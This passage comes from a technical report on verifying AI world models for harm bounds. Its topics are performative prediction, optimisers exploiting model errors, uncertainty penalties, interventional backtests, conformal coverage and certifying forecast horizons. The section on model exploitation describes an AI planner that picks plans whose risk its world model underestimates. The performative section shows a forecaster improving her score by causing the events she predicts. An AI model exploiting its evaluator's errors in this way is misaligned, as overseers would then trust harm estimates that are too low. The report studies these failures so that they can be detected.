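*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and the model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on D(θ). A backtest instead measures the loss on data from before deployment.

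Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of the event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who ignores her own influence says 70%, and the event then happens 74% of the time. If she retrains on the new data, she says 74% and the event happens 74.8% of the time. With repeated retraining, her forecast settles at 75%, where it matches the event's actual frequency. Perdomo and colleagues call such a fixed point *performatively stable*.

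A forecast of 83%, however, gets a better expected Brier score than the stable forecast (0.183 compared with 0.188), because it raises the event's frequency to 77% and so makes the event more predictable. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Here the forecaster gains by exaggerating. If the event were a loan default, she would improve her score by causing defaults.

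Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice", because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold.

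Suppose grid operators reroute power whenever the forecast risk of an overload is 5% or more. Rerouting cuts the risk to 1%, and without it the risk is 10%. No single forecast can be accurate, because any forecast of 5% or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low. A forecaster can still pass a calibration check that groups 4.9% and 5.0% together if she chooses between them at random, with a probability of about 55% for 5.0%. Overloads then follow about 5% of her forecasts, although the real risk on any given day is either 1% or 10%.

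Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can always be calibrated, however people respond, but may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Farina and Perdomo showed how to find a stable random mixture of models using a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of model parameters. This improves greatly on earlier methods, but it assumes a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, and a network with a billion parameters would need too many deployments to be practical.

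Performativity, where predictions change the outcomes they predict, can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. It now uses a survival model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone was treated, six-month survival was 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% for the others, and that without treatment the 40% falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because withholding radiotherapy has lowered survival among the patients it predicted would die sooner.

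A calibration check would show that survival was 20% instead of the predicted 40%. But calibration also fails when a forecast helps, for instance when operators prevent an overload because the model predicted it. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that stays calibrated before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it was useless for decisions. Engineers who monitor only accuracy after deployment therefore can't tell a harmful model from a helpful one.

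### Optimisers find the model's mistakes

An AI system that uses a world model to choose its actions tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *model exploitation*. It can happen even if the model has no bias on average.

Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 plans, each with a true 2% chance of cutting off the hospital. The world model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 23 plans will appear to meet a 1% limit, and the safest-looking one will have an estimated risk of about 0.4%. If the system chooses that plan, it will underestimate the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, and this error tends to grow as the system considers more plans.

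*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that, like MBPO's, subtracts a margin from the imagined return. The margin grows with the length of the rollout and with the model's *worst* one-step error in the region where the agent uses it, so it can be large even if the average held-out error is tiny.

This problem is common when robots learn inside video world models. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that predicts a successful grasp for actions that fail when executed. Training on such rollouts rewards the agent for failed actions, and as the agent's behaviour changes, it moves further from the world model's training data.

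Planners don't always exploit their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging robot and found only small differences, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. That helps with control, but setting a 30-day harm bound still requires predicting where 30 days of replanning will lead.

### What uncertainty penalties achieve

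The standard defence is to penalise the agent for going where the model is unsure. MOPO, a method from 2020, replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this type usually estimate u from ensemble disagreement.

Zymla and colleagues trained walking policies in this way on their ANYmal-D world model and then tested them in a physics simulator. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. The gap between imagined and simulated returns shrank as the penalty weight λ increased, partly because a stronger penalty also lowers the imagined reward. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself mean a better policy.

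Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give uncertain steps less weight instead of lowering their reward. An imagined step with uncertainty u counts 1/(1 + λu) as much as a fully trusted one. In tests on eight families of simulated control tasks, with settings beyond the range in the training data, the method had a higher average return than five earlier methods in all eight. They trained the part of the agent that estimates long-run reward only on real data, because they proved that imagined data can bias it in proportion to the model's error.

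However, a better return does not establish a bound. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that the penalised return is a lower limit on the real one if the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. This condition fails when the networks share a mistake. In the example with 1,000 plans, if the networks share their errors and disagree equally about every plan, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. It would have to add about 1.6 percentage points to the chosen plan's estimated risk just to cover the error in that estimate.

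Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to what a harm bound needs. A safety filter, trained inside the world model, treats entering an uncertain region as a failure and replaces actions that would lead there. During learning, it had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures. They say the method still gives no rigorous guarantee.

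### A baseline for actions nobody has taken

Climatology describes what happened under past policies, so it can't serve as the baseline for an action with no record. Two other baselines can partly replace it.

The rate of harm under the current operators is the right baseline for deciding whether to deploy the AI system. Dalrymple's example of a specification needs a similar baseline, since it counts only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. But comparing harm rates doesn't show whether the world model can predict the effects of actions.

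The natural baseline for predicting the effects of interventions is a forecast that uses the current state but ignores the action. It gives the same probability of a power cut whether the system turns the reserve line on or off. A world model has skill at predicting interventions only if it beats this baseline on cases where someone varied the action. Its horizon for interventions is the lead time at which that advantage ends. This horizon could be much shorter than the ordinary skill horizon if the model doesn't capture the reserve line's effect.

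### Trials, stages and old logs

**Randomised trials** remove confounding because hidden causes can't influence an action decided by a coin flip. If the engineers switched the reserve line on at random, the records would show its real effect. They could also assign whole 30-day periods at random to the AI system or the human operators, which would measure the rate of harm without a world model. But by the earlier arithmetic, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 separate periods with no harm, and the trial exposes the hospital to the risk under study. A small trial can also miss the effects of many people responding together. For example, a trial on one street wouldn't reveal the new peak that may form when a whole region shifts its demand to a cheap hour.

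Staged deployment keeps the density ratio small. Engineers let the AI system change its behaviour in stages, with no state-action pair becoming more than twice as common in any stage. They refit and retest the model after each one. Six stages are enough for a fiftyfold change. If the tested error is 0.0001 each time, the error in the next stage is at most 0.0002, so the total error stays within the tolerance of one percentage point for 50 steps instead of 2. An action that has never been recorded still needs a first trial, preferably under close supervision.

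Jiang and colleagues trained a world model on 1,500 robot trajectories and improved the policy inside it. They then collected 1,000 more trajectories with the new policy and refined the model. Starting from a policy with one demonstration per task, they raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that also trains inside a world model reached 50.9% with the same number of trajectories. Jiang and colleagues also used a more stable video model and started some rollouts close to the critical moments, so refining the model accounts for only part of the gain.

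**Off-policy evaluation** estimates how a new policy would do from logs of an old one, by giving more weight to the records that resemble the new policy's choices. It adds no new risk, but engineers must know how the old policy chose its actions, and the method works only over short horizons. Suppose the logs contain records of 3,000 separate periods in which operators chose between two settings each day by coin flip, and the new policy would make one particular choice each day. About 94 records match the new policy for the first 5 days, and about 3 match for the first 10. The chance that even one matches for 30 days is about 1 in 360,000. If none of the 94 records contains a power cut, engineers could conclude only that the 5-day risk of one is below about 3%.

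### Interventional backtests

An *interventional backtest* changes the actions, carries them out and scores the model's forecasts of the results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for robot world models in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then executed each altered sequence to see whether it still succeeded.

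In one set of simulated tasks, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 succeeded. A released world model rated 79% of the failures as successes. When Xu and colleagues compared the model's ratings for successes and failures, the success got the higher rating about half the time, no better than a forecast that ignored the actions. The same system completed 98% of these tasks when it chose its own actions, but in those situations it rarely had to recognise a failure.

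Further training on altered sequences cut the share of failures rated as successes to 30%, and successes now got the higher rating in 74% of comparisons. But the model also rated 38% of successes as failures, compared with 31% for a version that had the same amount of extra training without the altered sequences. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it rated 99% of successes as failures. A harm forecast could similarly look cautious because it predicts harm for almost every action, which would make it useless for choosing between them.

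Ordinary tests can miss this weakness. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored video world models on recorded robot actions and on 160 altered ones. For recorded actions, it measured how closely the predicted video matched the real one, in decibels (higher is better). The altered actions had no real video, so three people checked the predicted videos for physical errors, such as an object rising although the gripper missed it.

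| Model | Match to real video, recorded actions | Videos with interaction errors, altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0, an earlier model | 19.9 | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue before training on altered actions | 22.7 | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue after training on altered actions | 23.1 | 6.3% |

A user who compared the models on recorded actions would have chosen the early DreamTrue over GE-Sim 2.0, even though DreamTrue made over six times as many interaction errors when the actions changed. These figures are weaker evidence than the executed outcomes in the study by Xu and colleagues, because a plausible video can still be wrong.

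Other researchers test whether a world model predicts the success rates of whole policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot policies, each tested in 90 sessions. This is good evidence that the model can rank those policies, but its estimates of risk could still be too high or too low. If the real failure rates are 10%, 20% and 30% and a model predicts 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is perfect even though every predicted risk is half the real one. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) erred in this direction, making tasks look easier than they were on real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the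 model.

For the grid, an interventional backtest would vary the AI system's actions from similar starting conditions and compare the world model with the action-blind forecast at each lead time. It should include plans the system chose by optimising against the model, since those are the plans it will carry out, and test them on outcomes that were not used to choose them. The engineers can test only safe actions on the real grid. For the rest, they would need a physical test rig or a detailed simulator. A horizon measured there applies to the hospital only if the rig or simulator fails in the same ways as the real grid.

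## Conformal prediction: coverage guarantees for forecasts many steps ahead

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the ranges are wider, but it depends on an assumption about the data that a single time series usually violates. Methods for forecasts many steps ahead therefore weaken either the assumption or the guarantee, and a harm bound needs one of the stronger guarantees.

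### Split conformal prediction and its proof

The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. To build an interval that misses the outcome with probability at most a:

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Compute the model's absolute error on each calibration case, and sort these errors.
4. Let k be (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. Take the kth smallest error, q. The interval for a new case is the model's forecast plus or minus q.

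With 99 calibration cases and a at 10%, k is 90, so q is the 90th smallest error.

The proof assumes that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, as defined earlier. If we rank all n + 1 errors, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank. The interval contains the outcome whenever the new error is among the k smallest, which happens with probability at least k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − a)(n + 1), the coverage is at least 1 − a.

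If k is larger than n, there is no kth smallest error. The formula in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) then gives an infinite threshold, so the interval includes every possible value. A finite interval therefore needs at least 1/a − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so the true miss rate with any one set may be higher than a. With 99 cases and a at 1%, q is the largest of the 99 errors. If the cases are independent, there is a 37% chance that the interval's true miss rate is above 1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 2%. To be 95% sure that it is at most 1%, engineers need 299 cases, which matches the earlier arithmetic for trials with no event.

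### Why a single time series breaks the assumption

In a time series, the order of the cases carries information. Overlapping forecasts tend to have similar errors, and the size of the errors can change over time. If demand forecasts have normally distributed errors with twice the standard deviation in winter as in summer, a 90% interval calibrated in summer would cover only 59% of winter outcomes. Exchangeability also fails if the grid gains customers, or if an AI system replaces the operators who produced the records.

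If the assumption fails, coverage is no longer guaranteed, but the intervals may still contain the outcome as often as intended. Forecasters calibrate on the most recent cases instead of a random sample, calibrate each lead time separately, and check the coverage in a backtest.

### Marginal, per-step, joint and conditional coverage

"90% coverage" can describe several guarantees. *Marginal* coverage is an average over all conditions. For forecasts many steps ahead, it can be *per-step*, which applies to each lead time separately, or *joint*, which requires the whole path to stay inside the predicted region. *Conditional* coverage must hold for each current state, such as a cold evening with one line out of service.

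Suppose the grid engineers have 30 daily intervals, each with 99% coverage. Their joint coverage, the probability that all 30 contain their outcomes, could be anywhere from 70% to 99%, and is 74% if the misses are independent. An overload on any one of the 30 days can cut off the hospital, so a 30-day harm bound needs joint coverage.

Good marginal coverage can also hide poor coverage in dangerous conditions. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) simulated data in which two inputs determined how much the outcome varied. Split conformal intervals covered 89.8% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% where both inputs were low and 70.6% where both were high.

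If the current state varies continuously, so that no exact state ever repeats, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still give useful intervals. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage in every state, and an imaginary grid is identical to the real one except in a tiny range of states around today's, where demand is a billion megawatts. If that range is small enough, past records will almost certainly contain no case from it, so the method has the same data for both grids and must give the same interval. On the imaginary grid, that interval must include a billion megawatts at least 90% of the time, so on the real grid it must do so almost as often. The same argument works for any number, however large, so the interval's expected width is infinite.

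Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each of a few broad groups of states, but this takes more data. If one day in 100 is dangerous, collecting the 99 dangerous days needed for a finite interval with a 1% miss rate takes about 27 years.

The main multi-step methods offer these guarantees:

| Method | Assumption about the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | Many exchangeable series | Joint coverage, for any number of series |
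| Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) | None | Long-run miss rate at each step |
| AcMCP, which uses correlated errors | None about the distribution | Long-run coverage at each step |
| O²CP, which optimises across steps | Same as the method it adjusts | Long-run miss rate at each step |
| TRACK-J | One stationary series whose memory fades | Approximate joint coverage, overall and for a given state |

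### A Bonferroni correction across steps

If the engineers had records from many similar grids, they could treat each whole trajectory as one exchangeable case. The probability of missing at least one of H steps is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. A *Bonferroni correction* therefore sets the miss rate for each step to a/H, which guarantees joint coverage of at least 1 − a regardless of how the errors depend on each other.

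Splitting the miss rate equally across steps requires many calibration trajectories. For a joint miss rate of 1% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.01%, so finite intervals require at least 9,999 trajectories. For 30 daily steps, they require at least 2,999. One grid would take about 246 years to produce that many separate 30-day periods, and those periods might not be exchangeable.

The correction also widens the intervals. With normal errors, an interval for a single step extends 2.58 standard deviations either side of the forecast at 99% coverage, and 3.89 at 99.99%. Nearly all of that extra width is necessary if errors at different steps are independent. But errors in multi-step forecasts tend to be positively correlated, so much of it is often unnecessary.

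Joint coverage is possible with less data than this. Engineers can divide the error at each step by its typical size in the training set, then score each trajectory by its largest scaled error. Split conformal prediction on that score needs only 99 trajectories for a joint miss rate of 1%. If each trajectory is a separate 30-day period, that is about eight years of records, although the periods would still have to be exchangeable.

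### Long-run guarantees for a single series

Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, drops exchangeability altogether. It adjusts the miss rate it uses to build each interval, called the working rate aₜ, after every outcome:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − missₜ)

Here a is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.05 percentage points.

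Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the average miss rate equals

a + (a₁ − a_{T+1})/(γT)

The working rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With these settings, the finite-sample version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) puts the average miss rate within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The paper extends ACI to many steps by running it separately at each lead time.

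The proof makes no assumption about how the data arise, so it gives no guarantee for any particular forecast. Someone who issued an infinite interval nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also reach 90% coverage. Infinite intervals also occur in practice. In one comparison, Wang and Hyndman chose ACI's step size to make its coverage about as steady as their own method's. The working rate then often fell low enough to make an interval infinite, and they had to cap 12% to 89% of the intervals, depending on the data set and lead time.

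Feedback also takes longer for forecasts further ahead. An operator who issues a 30-day forecast every day will issue 29 more before learning whether the first was right. In Wang and Hyndman's bound, this delay alone allows a coverage shortfall of up to 2 percentage points after 3,000 scored forecasts.

Their method, AcMCP, uses the fact that errors carry over from one step to the next. In the autoregressive example from the scoring section, the two-step error is 0.9 times the one-step error plus a new surprise. AcMCP predicts the error at each lead time by averaging the predictions of two simple models, one based on past errors at that lead time and one based on predicted errors at shorter lead times. It shifts the interval accordingly, and a feedback rule like ACI's corrects the coverage. The long-run guarantee holds even if these predictions are poor.

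For daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, AcMCP's intervals were on average 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead than those of a version that treated each lead time separately. But Wang and Hyndman warn that good average coverage doesn't ensure good coverage in extreme temperatures or at high demand, the conditions that matter most to the grid operator.

*Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) shows that the long-run miss rate still converges to the target when the working rate can vary within a set range around ACI's value, for example from 5% to 15% when ACI would use 10%. The paper's method, O²CP, uses an optimiser to choose the rates for all lead times together, based on past errors from similar forecasts. Compared with plain ACI, this reduced the average size of the prediction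 sets by 16% for vehicle paths and 10% for flu hospitalisations, but made no difference for electricity demand.

In the same tests, a Bonferroni method produced sets roughly twice as large as ACI's for cyclone tracks, electricity and weather, and over three times as large for flu. This isn't a fair comparison of efficiency, because the Bonferroni method aims for joint coverage and ACI doesn't. A harm bound needs joint coverage, so ACI's narrower intervals are not a substitute for the Bonferroni sets.

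### Joint regions for one stationary series

He and Yang aim for joint coverage with only one series. They assume that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and that the distant past has little influence on the future. Their joint method, TRACK-J, divides the squared error at each step by its recent average for that lead time, then averages these ratios over all steps to get one score per trajectory. It sets the threshold mostly from past cases whose conditions resemble the current ones.

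The coverage is only approximate. With enough smoothness, He and Yang's bound on the coverage error is an unspecified constant times

n^(−1/(d + 2)) + √(D/n)

where n is the number of past scores, d is the number of variables used to compare conditions, and D measures how much of the record goes into each score. D grows by 2 with each extra step ahead. Suppose the grid engineers have ten years of daily data and forecast 30 days ahead. They compare conditions on two variables, refit the model on the last 100 days and average past errors over another 100. The two terms are then about 0.13 and 0.28. Reducing the second to 0.01 would take around 7,000 years of data. The theorem therefore shows that the error shrinks as the record grows, but it can't certify a 1% miss rate from any realistic record.

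The experiments are more encouraging. He and Yang compared TRACK-J with a Bonferroni method on hourly wind power and bicycle rentals, with a joint coverage target of 90%. They also measured coverage in four groups of conditions. The table gives each region's size as the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Data and steps ahead | Method | Joint coverage | Range across groups | Average size |
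|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 3 | TRACK-J | 90.0% | 87.7–91.0% | 127 |
| | Bonferroni | 96.5% | 91.1–97.6% | 152 |
| Wind, 10 | TRACK-J | 90.4% | 84.3–91.7% | 205 |
| | Bonferroni | 97.8% | 96.3–98.2% | 235 |
| Bicycles, 3 | TRACK-J | 90.2% | 89.4–92.4% | 2.35 |
| | Bonferroni | 92.3% | 86.3–100% | 2.65 |
| Bicycles, 10 | TRACK-J | 89.5% | 88.4–97.0% | 3.93 |
| | Bonferroni | 90.8% | 87.6–100% | 3.99 |

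TRACK-J's coverage was closer to the target overall, and its regions were smaller. But for wind power, the Bonferroni method's coverage stayed above 90% in every group, while TRACK-J's fell to 84.3% in one. For a harm bound, too much coverage is safer than too little.

Volume is also a misleading measure here, because a smaller region can allow a larger error at a single step. TRACK-J limits the average squared error, so its region allows one large error if the others are small. With 10 independent normal errors and 90% joint coverage, such a region allows an error of up to 4.0 standard deviations at a single step, compared with 2.6 for the Bonferroni intervals, even though its size by the table's measure is about 15% smaller. This matters if one overloaded afternoon is enough to cut off the hospital, because the Bonferroni intervals can rule out overloads that TRACK-J's region allows.

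### How the methods compare on sales data

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) tested eight ways of building intervals on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using the same kind of statistical forecasting model for each. The forecasts ran 12 months ahead with a 90% coverage target. Five methods met the target: split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each lead time, ACI, AcMCP, a Bonferroni method judged on joint coverage, and the model's own intervals, which assume normal errors. The other three, all conformal methods, fell short.

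Sabashvili ranked the methods by the *Winkler score*, which is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/a times the distance of any miss, where a is the target miss rate. At a 10% target, missing by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. This prevents a method from scoring well just because its intervals are too narrow. Split conformal prediction came first, the model's own intervals second and ACI third, although the differences became statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series.

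So the simplest method can do well even when its proof doesn't apply. But Sabashvili averaged coverage over all 12 lead times, which can hide a failure at the longest ones. In Wang and Hyndman's test on monthly restaurant spending, split conformal intervals covered too much at short lead times and too little from month 8 onwards. With a tuned step size, ACI's coverage fell from 92% at month 1 to 86% at month 12. AcMCP still covered 92% at month 12, but its median interval was 64% wider.

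### Reading a horizon from interval width

Coverage can't show how far ahead a model can be trusted, because even an up-to-date climatology gives valid intervals at every lead time. As the model's forecasts become less informative, a well-calibrated interval widens but keeps its coverage.

One way to define the horizon is as the last lead time at which the model's intervals are narrower than climatology's at the same coverage. In the autoregressive example, the ratio of the two widths is √(1 − 0.81ʰ), so the percentage reduction in width equals the CRPS skill. If the user requires intervals at least 5% narrower, the horizon is 11 steps, the same as with a skill tolerance of 0.05.

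In practice, the horizon also depends on how the conformal method builds its intervals. Wang and Hyndman simulated a process in which each value depends on the previous two. If its noise is normal, climatology's 90% interval is 4.49 wide. The table compares that width with the narrowest valid interval that a forecaster who knew the process could issue, and with the average widths Wang and Hyndman measured.

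| Steps ahead | Best possible | AcMCP | ACI, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.55 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 4.68 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 4.86 | 5.32 |

By this standard, both conformal methods have a horizon of one step, although a better forecaster could beat climatology at step 3. The conformal intervals are wider partly because the methods correct coverage as the data arrive.

The horizon also depends on the miss rate the user accepts. In Hallberg Szabadváry's example of hourly electricity demand, with the target miss rate fixed at 10%, the average interval width grew from 0.54 one hour ahead to 0.99 at two hours and 1.71 at five. If the user can tolerate a width of at most 1, the horizon is two hours. When the target rose by 5 percentage points each hour, the width stayed below 1 until hour four, but by then a quarter of the intervals missed.

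For a harm bound, a more useful horizon is the last lead time at which the predicted range excludes harm. Suppose a line overloads when its load is more than 2 standard deviations above normal, and the load follows the autoregressive process. The engineers need only an upper limit, set so that the load exceeds it 1% of the time. This limit stays below the overload level for 6 steps if today's load is normal, 1 step if it is 1 standard deviation above normal, and 13 steps if it is 1 standard deviation below.

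Those limits hold only for each step separately. Using a Bonferroni correction to keep the chance of an overload at *any* step below 1% cuts the horizon from 6 steps to 3 when today's load is normal. If the line could carry 3 standard deviations above normal, each per-step limit would exclude an overload at every lead time, even long after the model has lost its skill, because climatology's 1% limit is only 2.33 standard deviations above normal.

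Today's risk of an overload can be above 1% even when the 99% joint region contains no overload. The guarantee averages over all days, but the engineers would act only on days when the region contains no overload. Any overload on those days counts as a miss, so such overloads can happen on at most 1% of all days. If only a tenth of days pass this check, the risk on those days could be as high as 10%.

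## Certifying a horizon from a backtest

Before anyone else relies on the grid engineers' 10-day horizon, an outside auditor should be able to repeat their test, and the test should limit the chance of certifying a horizon that is too long. Banks have used a simpler test of this kind since the 1990s to check their estimates of trading losses. Banking rules also specify when a bank must stop using a model.

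### A test that someone else can repeat

An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the quantity, the score, the baseline, the lead times and the acceptable chance of a wrong certificate, here 5%. Also set a *margin* m, the smallest skill that counts as a pass, and name the exact version of the model, including any correction to its output.
2. Choose the start dates by a fixed rule, such as every 30 days.
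3. At each start date, build the model and the baseline from only the data available then.
4. For each forecast, compute d = (1 − m) × baseline score − model score. Its average is positive exactly when the skill score is above m.
5. Test whether the average of d is above zero, first at the shortest lead time, then at the next. Stop at the first failure.
6. Report the last lead time that passed. It is a lower confidence limit on the horizon.

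The rule for choosing start dates also has to cover which periods are excluded. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested economists' average forecasts for eight economies. They left out periods with large changes in sales tax, which governments announce well in advance. This reduced the measured horizon for Japanese inflation from at least six quarters to three or four, depending on the test.

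Step 3 requires a gap between the training data and the start date. The outcome of a 30-day forecast that starts on 20 December isn't known until 19 January, so that forecast can't be in the training data for a model that the auditor tests from 1 January. The gap should also match how the operator will use the model. If the operator retrains it once a year, some tests should start nearly a year after training ended.

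### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test period reaches the model before the test. Splitting days at random between training and test data causes it, because a test day then falls between two training days with almost the same weather. Estimating the bias correction from the whole record causes it too.

Leakage is harder to rule out with pretrained models. If a world model includes a language model trained on web text up to 2025, its training data may include reports of a 2024 blackout that it has to predict in the backtest. The auditor often can't inspect the training data, so the safest test uses only outcomes from after all training ended, including pretraining. But then every new version starts with no test results. A developer who releases a version every six months will collect about six separate 30-day periods for each version before replacing it.

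Developers can also leak information from the test period by using it to choose among model versions. If they test 20 versions with no skill, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If all 20 instead have the same real skill, independent errors of 0.03 in the skill estimates will make the best-scoring version appear about 0.06 too skillful, which is more than a margin of 0.05 would cover.

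Public test years have this problem as well. Several of the learned weather models described earlier were tested on data from 2020 or 2022, so later developers could favour designs that do well in those years without training on them. An auditor can reserve a set of dates and use it once or, if the developers kept an honest count of the versions they tried, divide the 5% by that number.

### Testing the score difference

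The *Diebold–Mariano test* divides the average of d by its standard error. If the cases were independent, the standard error would be the standard deviation of d divided by √n. But score differences from neighbouring start dates are correlated, so the auditor has to include those correlations when calculating the variance of the average. If the correlation is 0.81 between neighbouring days and fades geometrically, ten years of daily forecasts give only as much information about the average as 380 or so independent ones.

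A *block bootstrap* handles the correlation by resampling. The auditor cuts the record into blocks of consecutive start dates, draws blocks at random with replacement until she has a record of the original length, and computes the average of d. She repeats this thousands of times, and the lead time passes if at least 95% of the averages are above zero. The blocks have to be longer than the correlation lasts, so a short record gives too few blocks for a reliable answer.

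Both methods can fail when the baseline is climatology and the margin is zero. Breitung and Knüppel explain that the usual critical values for the Diebold–Mariano test are then wrong, because a sensible forecast with no information repeats the long-run mean, so its scores differ from the baseline's only through estimation error. In one of their simulations, the standard test detected real one-step-ahead skill in 12% of runs with 50 forecasts and 20% of runs with 100.

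They propose regressing the outcomes on the forecasts and testing whether the slope is positive. In the same simulation, the test detected the skill in 61% and 81% of runs. But a positive slope shows only that the forecasts contain information, and they can still score worse than climatology, as the miscalibrated power-cut forecasts did at the medium lead time in the earlier example. For Italy's GDP growth, the regression test gave a horizon of five quarters and a test based on squared error gave one. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that biased forecasts may explain such gaps.

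A verifier that uses the model's probabilities unadjusted needs the score-based test. A positive margin also removes the statistical problem, because a forecast with skill of exactly 0.05 still differs from climatology.

### Testing lead times in a fixed order

Suppose the auditor tests 30 lead times at the 5% level and certifies the longest one that passes. If the model has no skill at any of them and the tests are independent, she has a 79% chance of certifying a horizon. With a Bonferroni correction, she would test each lead time at 0.17%, but she would need about three times as many cases to detect the same skill.

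*Fixed-sequence testing* tests each lead time at the full 5% level. The auditor tests lead time 1, then 2, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Let L be the first lead time at which the model really falls short of the standard. She can certify L or anything beyond it only if the model passes the test at L, which happens at most 5% of the time if the test is valid. This limit holds for any number of lead times and any correlation between the tests, even if skill doesn't fall steadily, but she has to fix the order before looking at the test data.

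The drawback is that one unlucky failure ends the procedure. If the model has a 90% chance of passing at each of the first 10 lead times, and the tests are independent, it passes all 10 only 35% of the time. In practice, tests at neighbouring lead times are usually correlated, which raises the chance of passing them all.

The rule also excludes skill that returns after a gap. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) describes a seasonal monthly series that is predictable 1 to 4 and 11 to 13 months ahead but not in between. Stopping at month 4 would mislead someone deciding whether an annual forecast is worth making, but it is right for a harm bound.

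Fixed-sequence testing is one of the methods in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general framework for choosing a model's settings with a statistical guarantee. Here the setting is the lead time. The user picks a tolerated risk α and an error level δ, and the framework tests, for each setting, the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it accepts has a risk of at most α. In the paper's experiments, fixed-sequence testing detected acceptable settings much more often than Bonferroni did. The guarantee assumes independent calibration cases, so the auditor should space the start dates widely. Otherwise she has to rely on the corrected standard errors, which are accurate only for large samples.

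*Conformal risk control* offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It extends split conformal prediction from missed outcomes to other losses and limits the average loss over all possible calibration sets. The loss must never fall as the lead time grows, which the auditor can ensure by counting a trajectory as failed from the first time its error exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose she has 99 exchangeable trajectories and tolerates a 5% failure rate. Conformal risk control accepts a lead time if at most 4 trajectories have failed by then, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. Fixed-sequence testing with δ at 5% allows only 1, because she must show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The stricter rule is better for a certificate that many people will rely on, because an unlucky calibration set would affect all of them.

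### Why the certificate needs a margin

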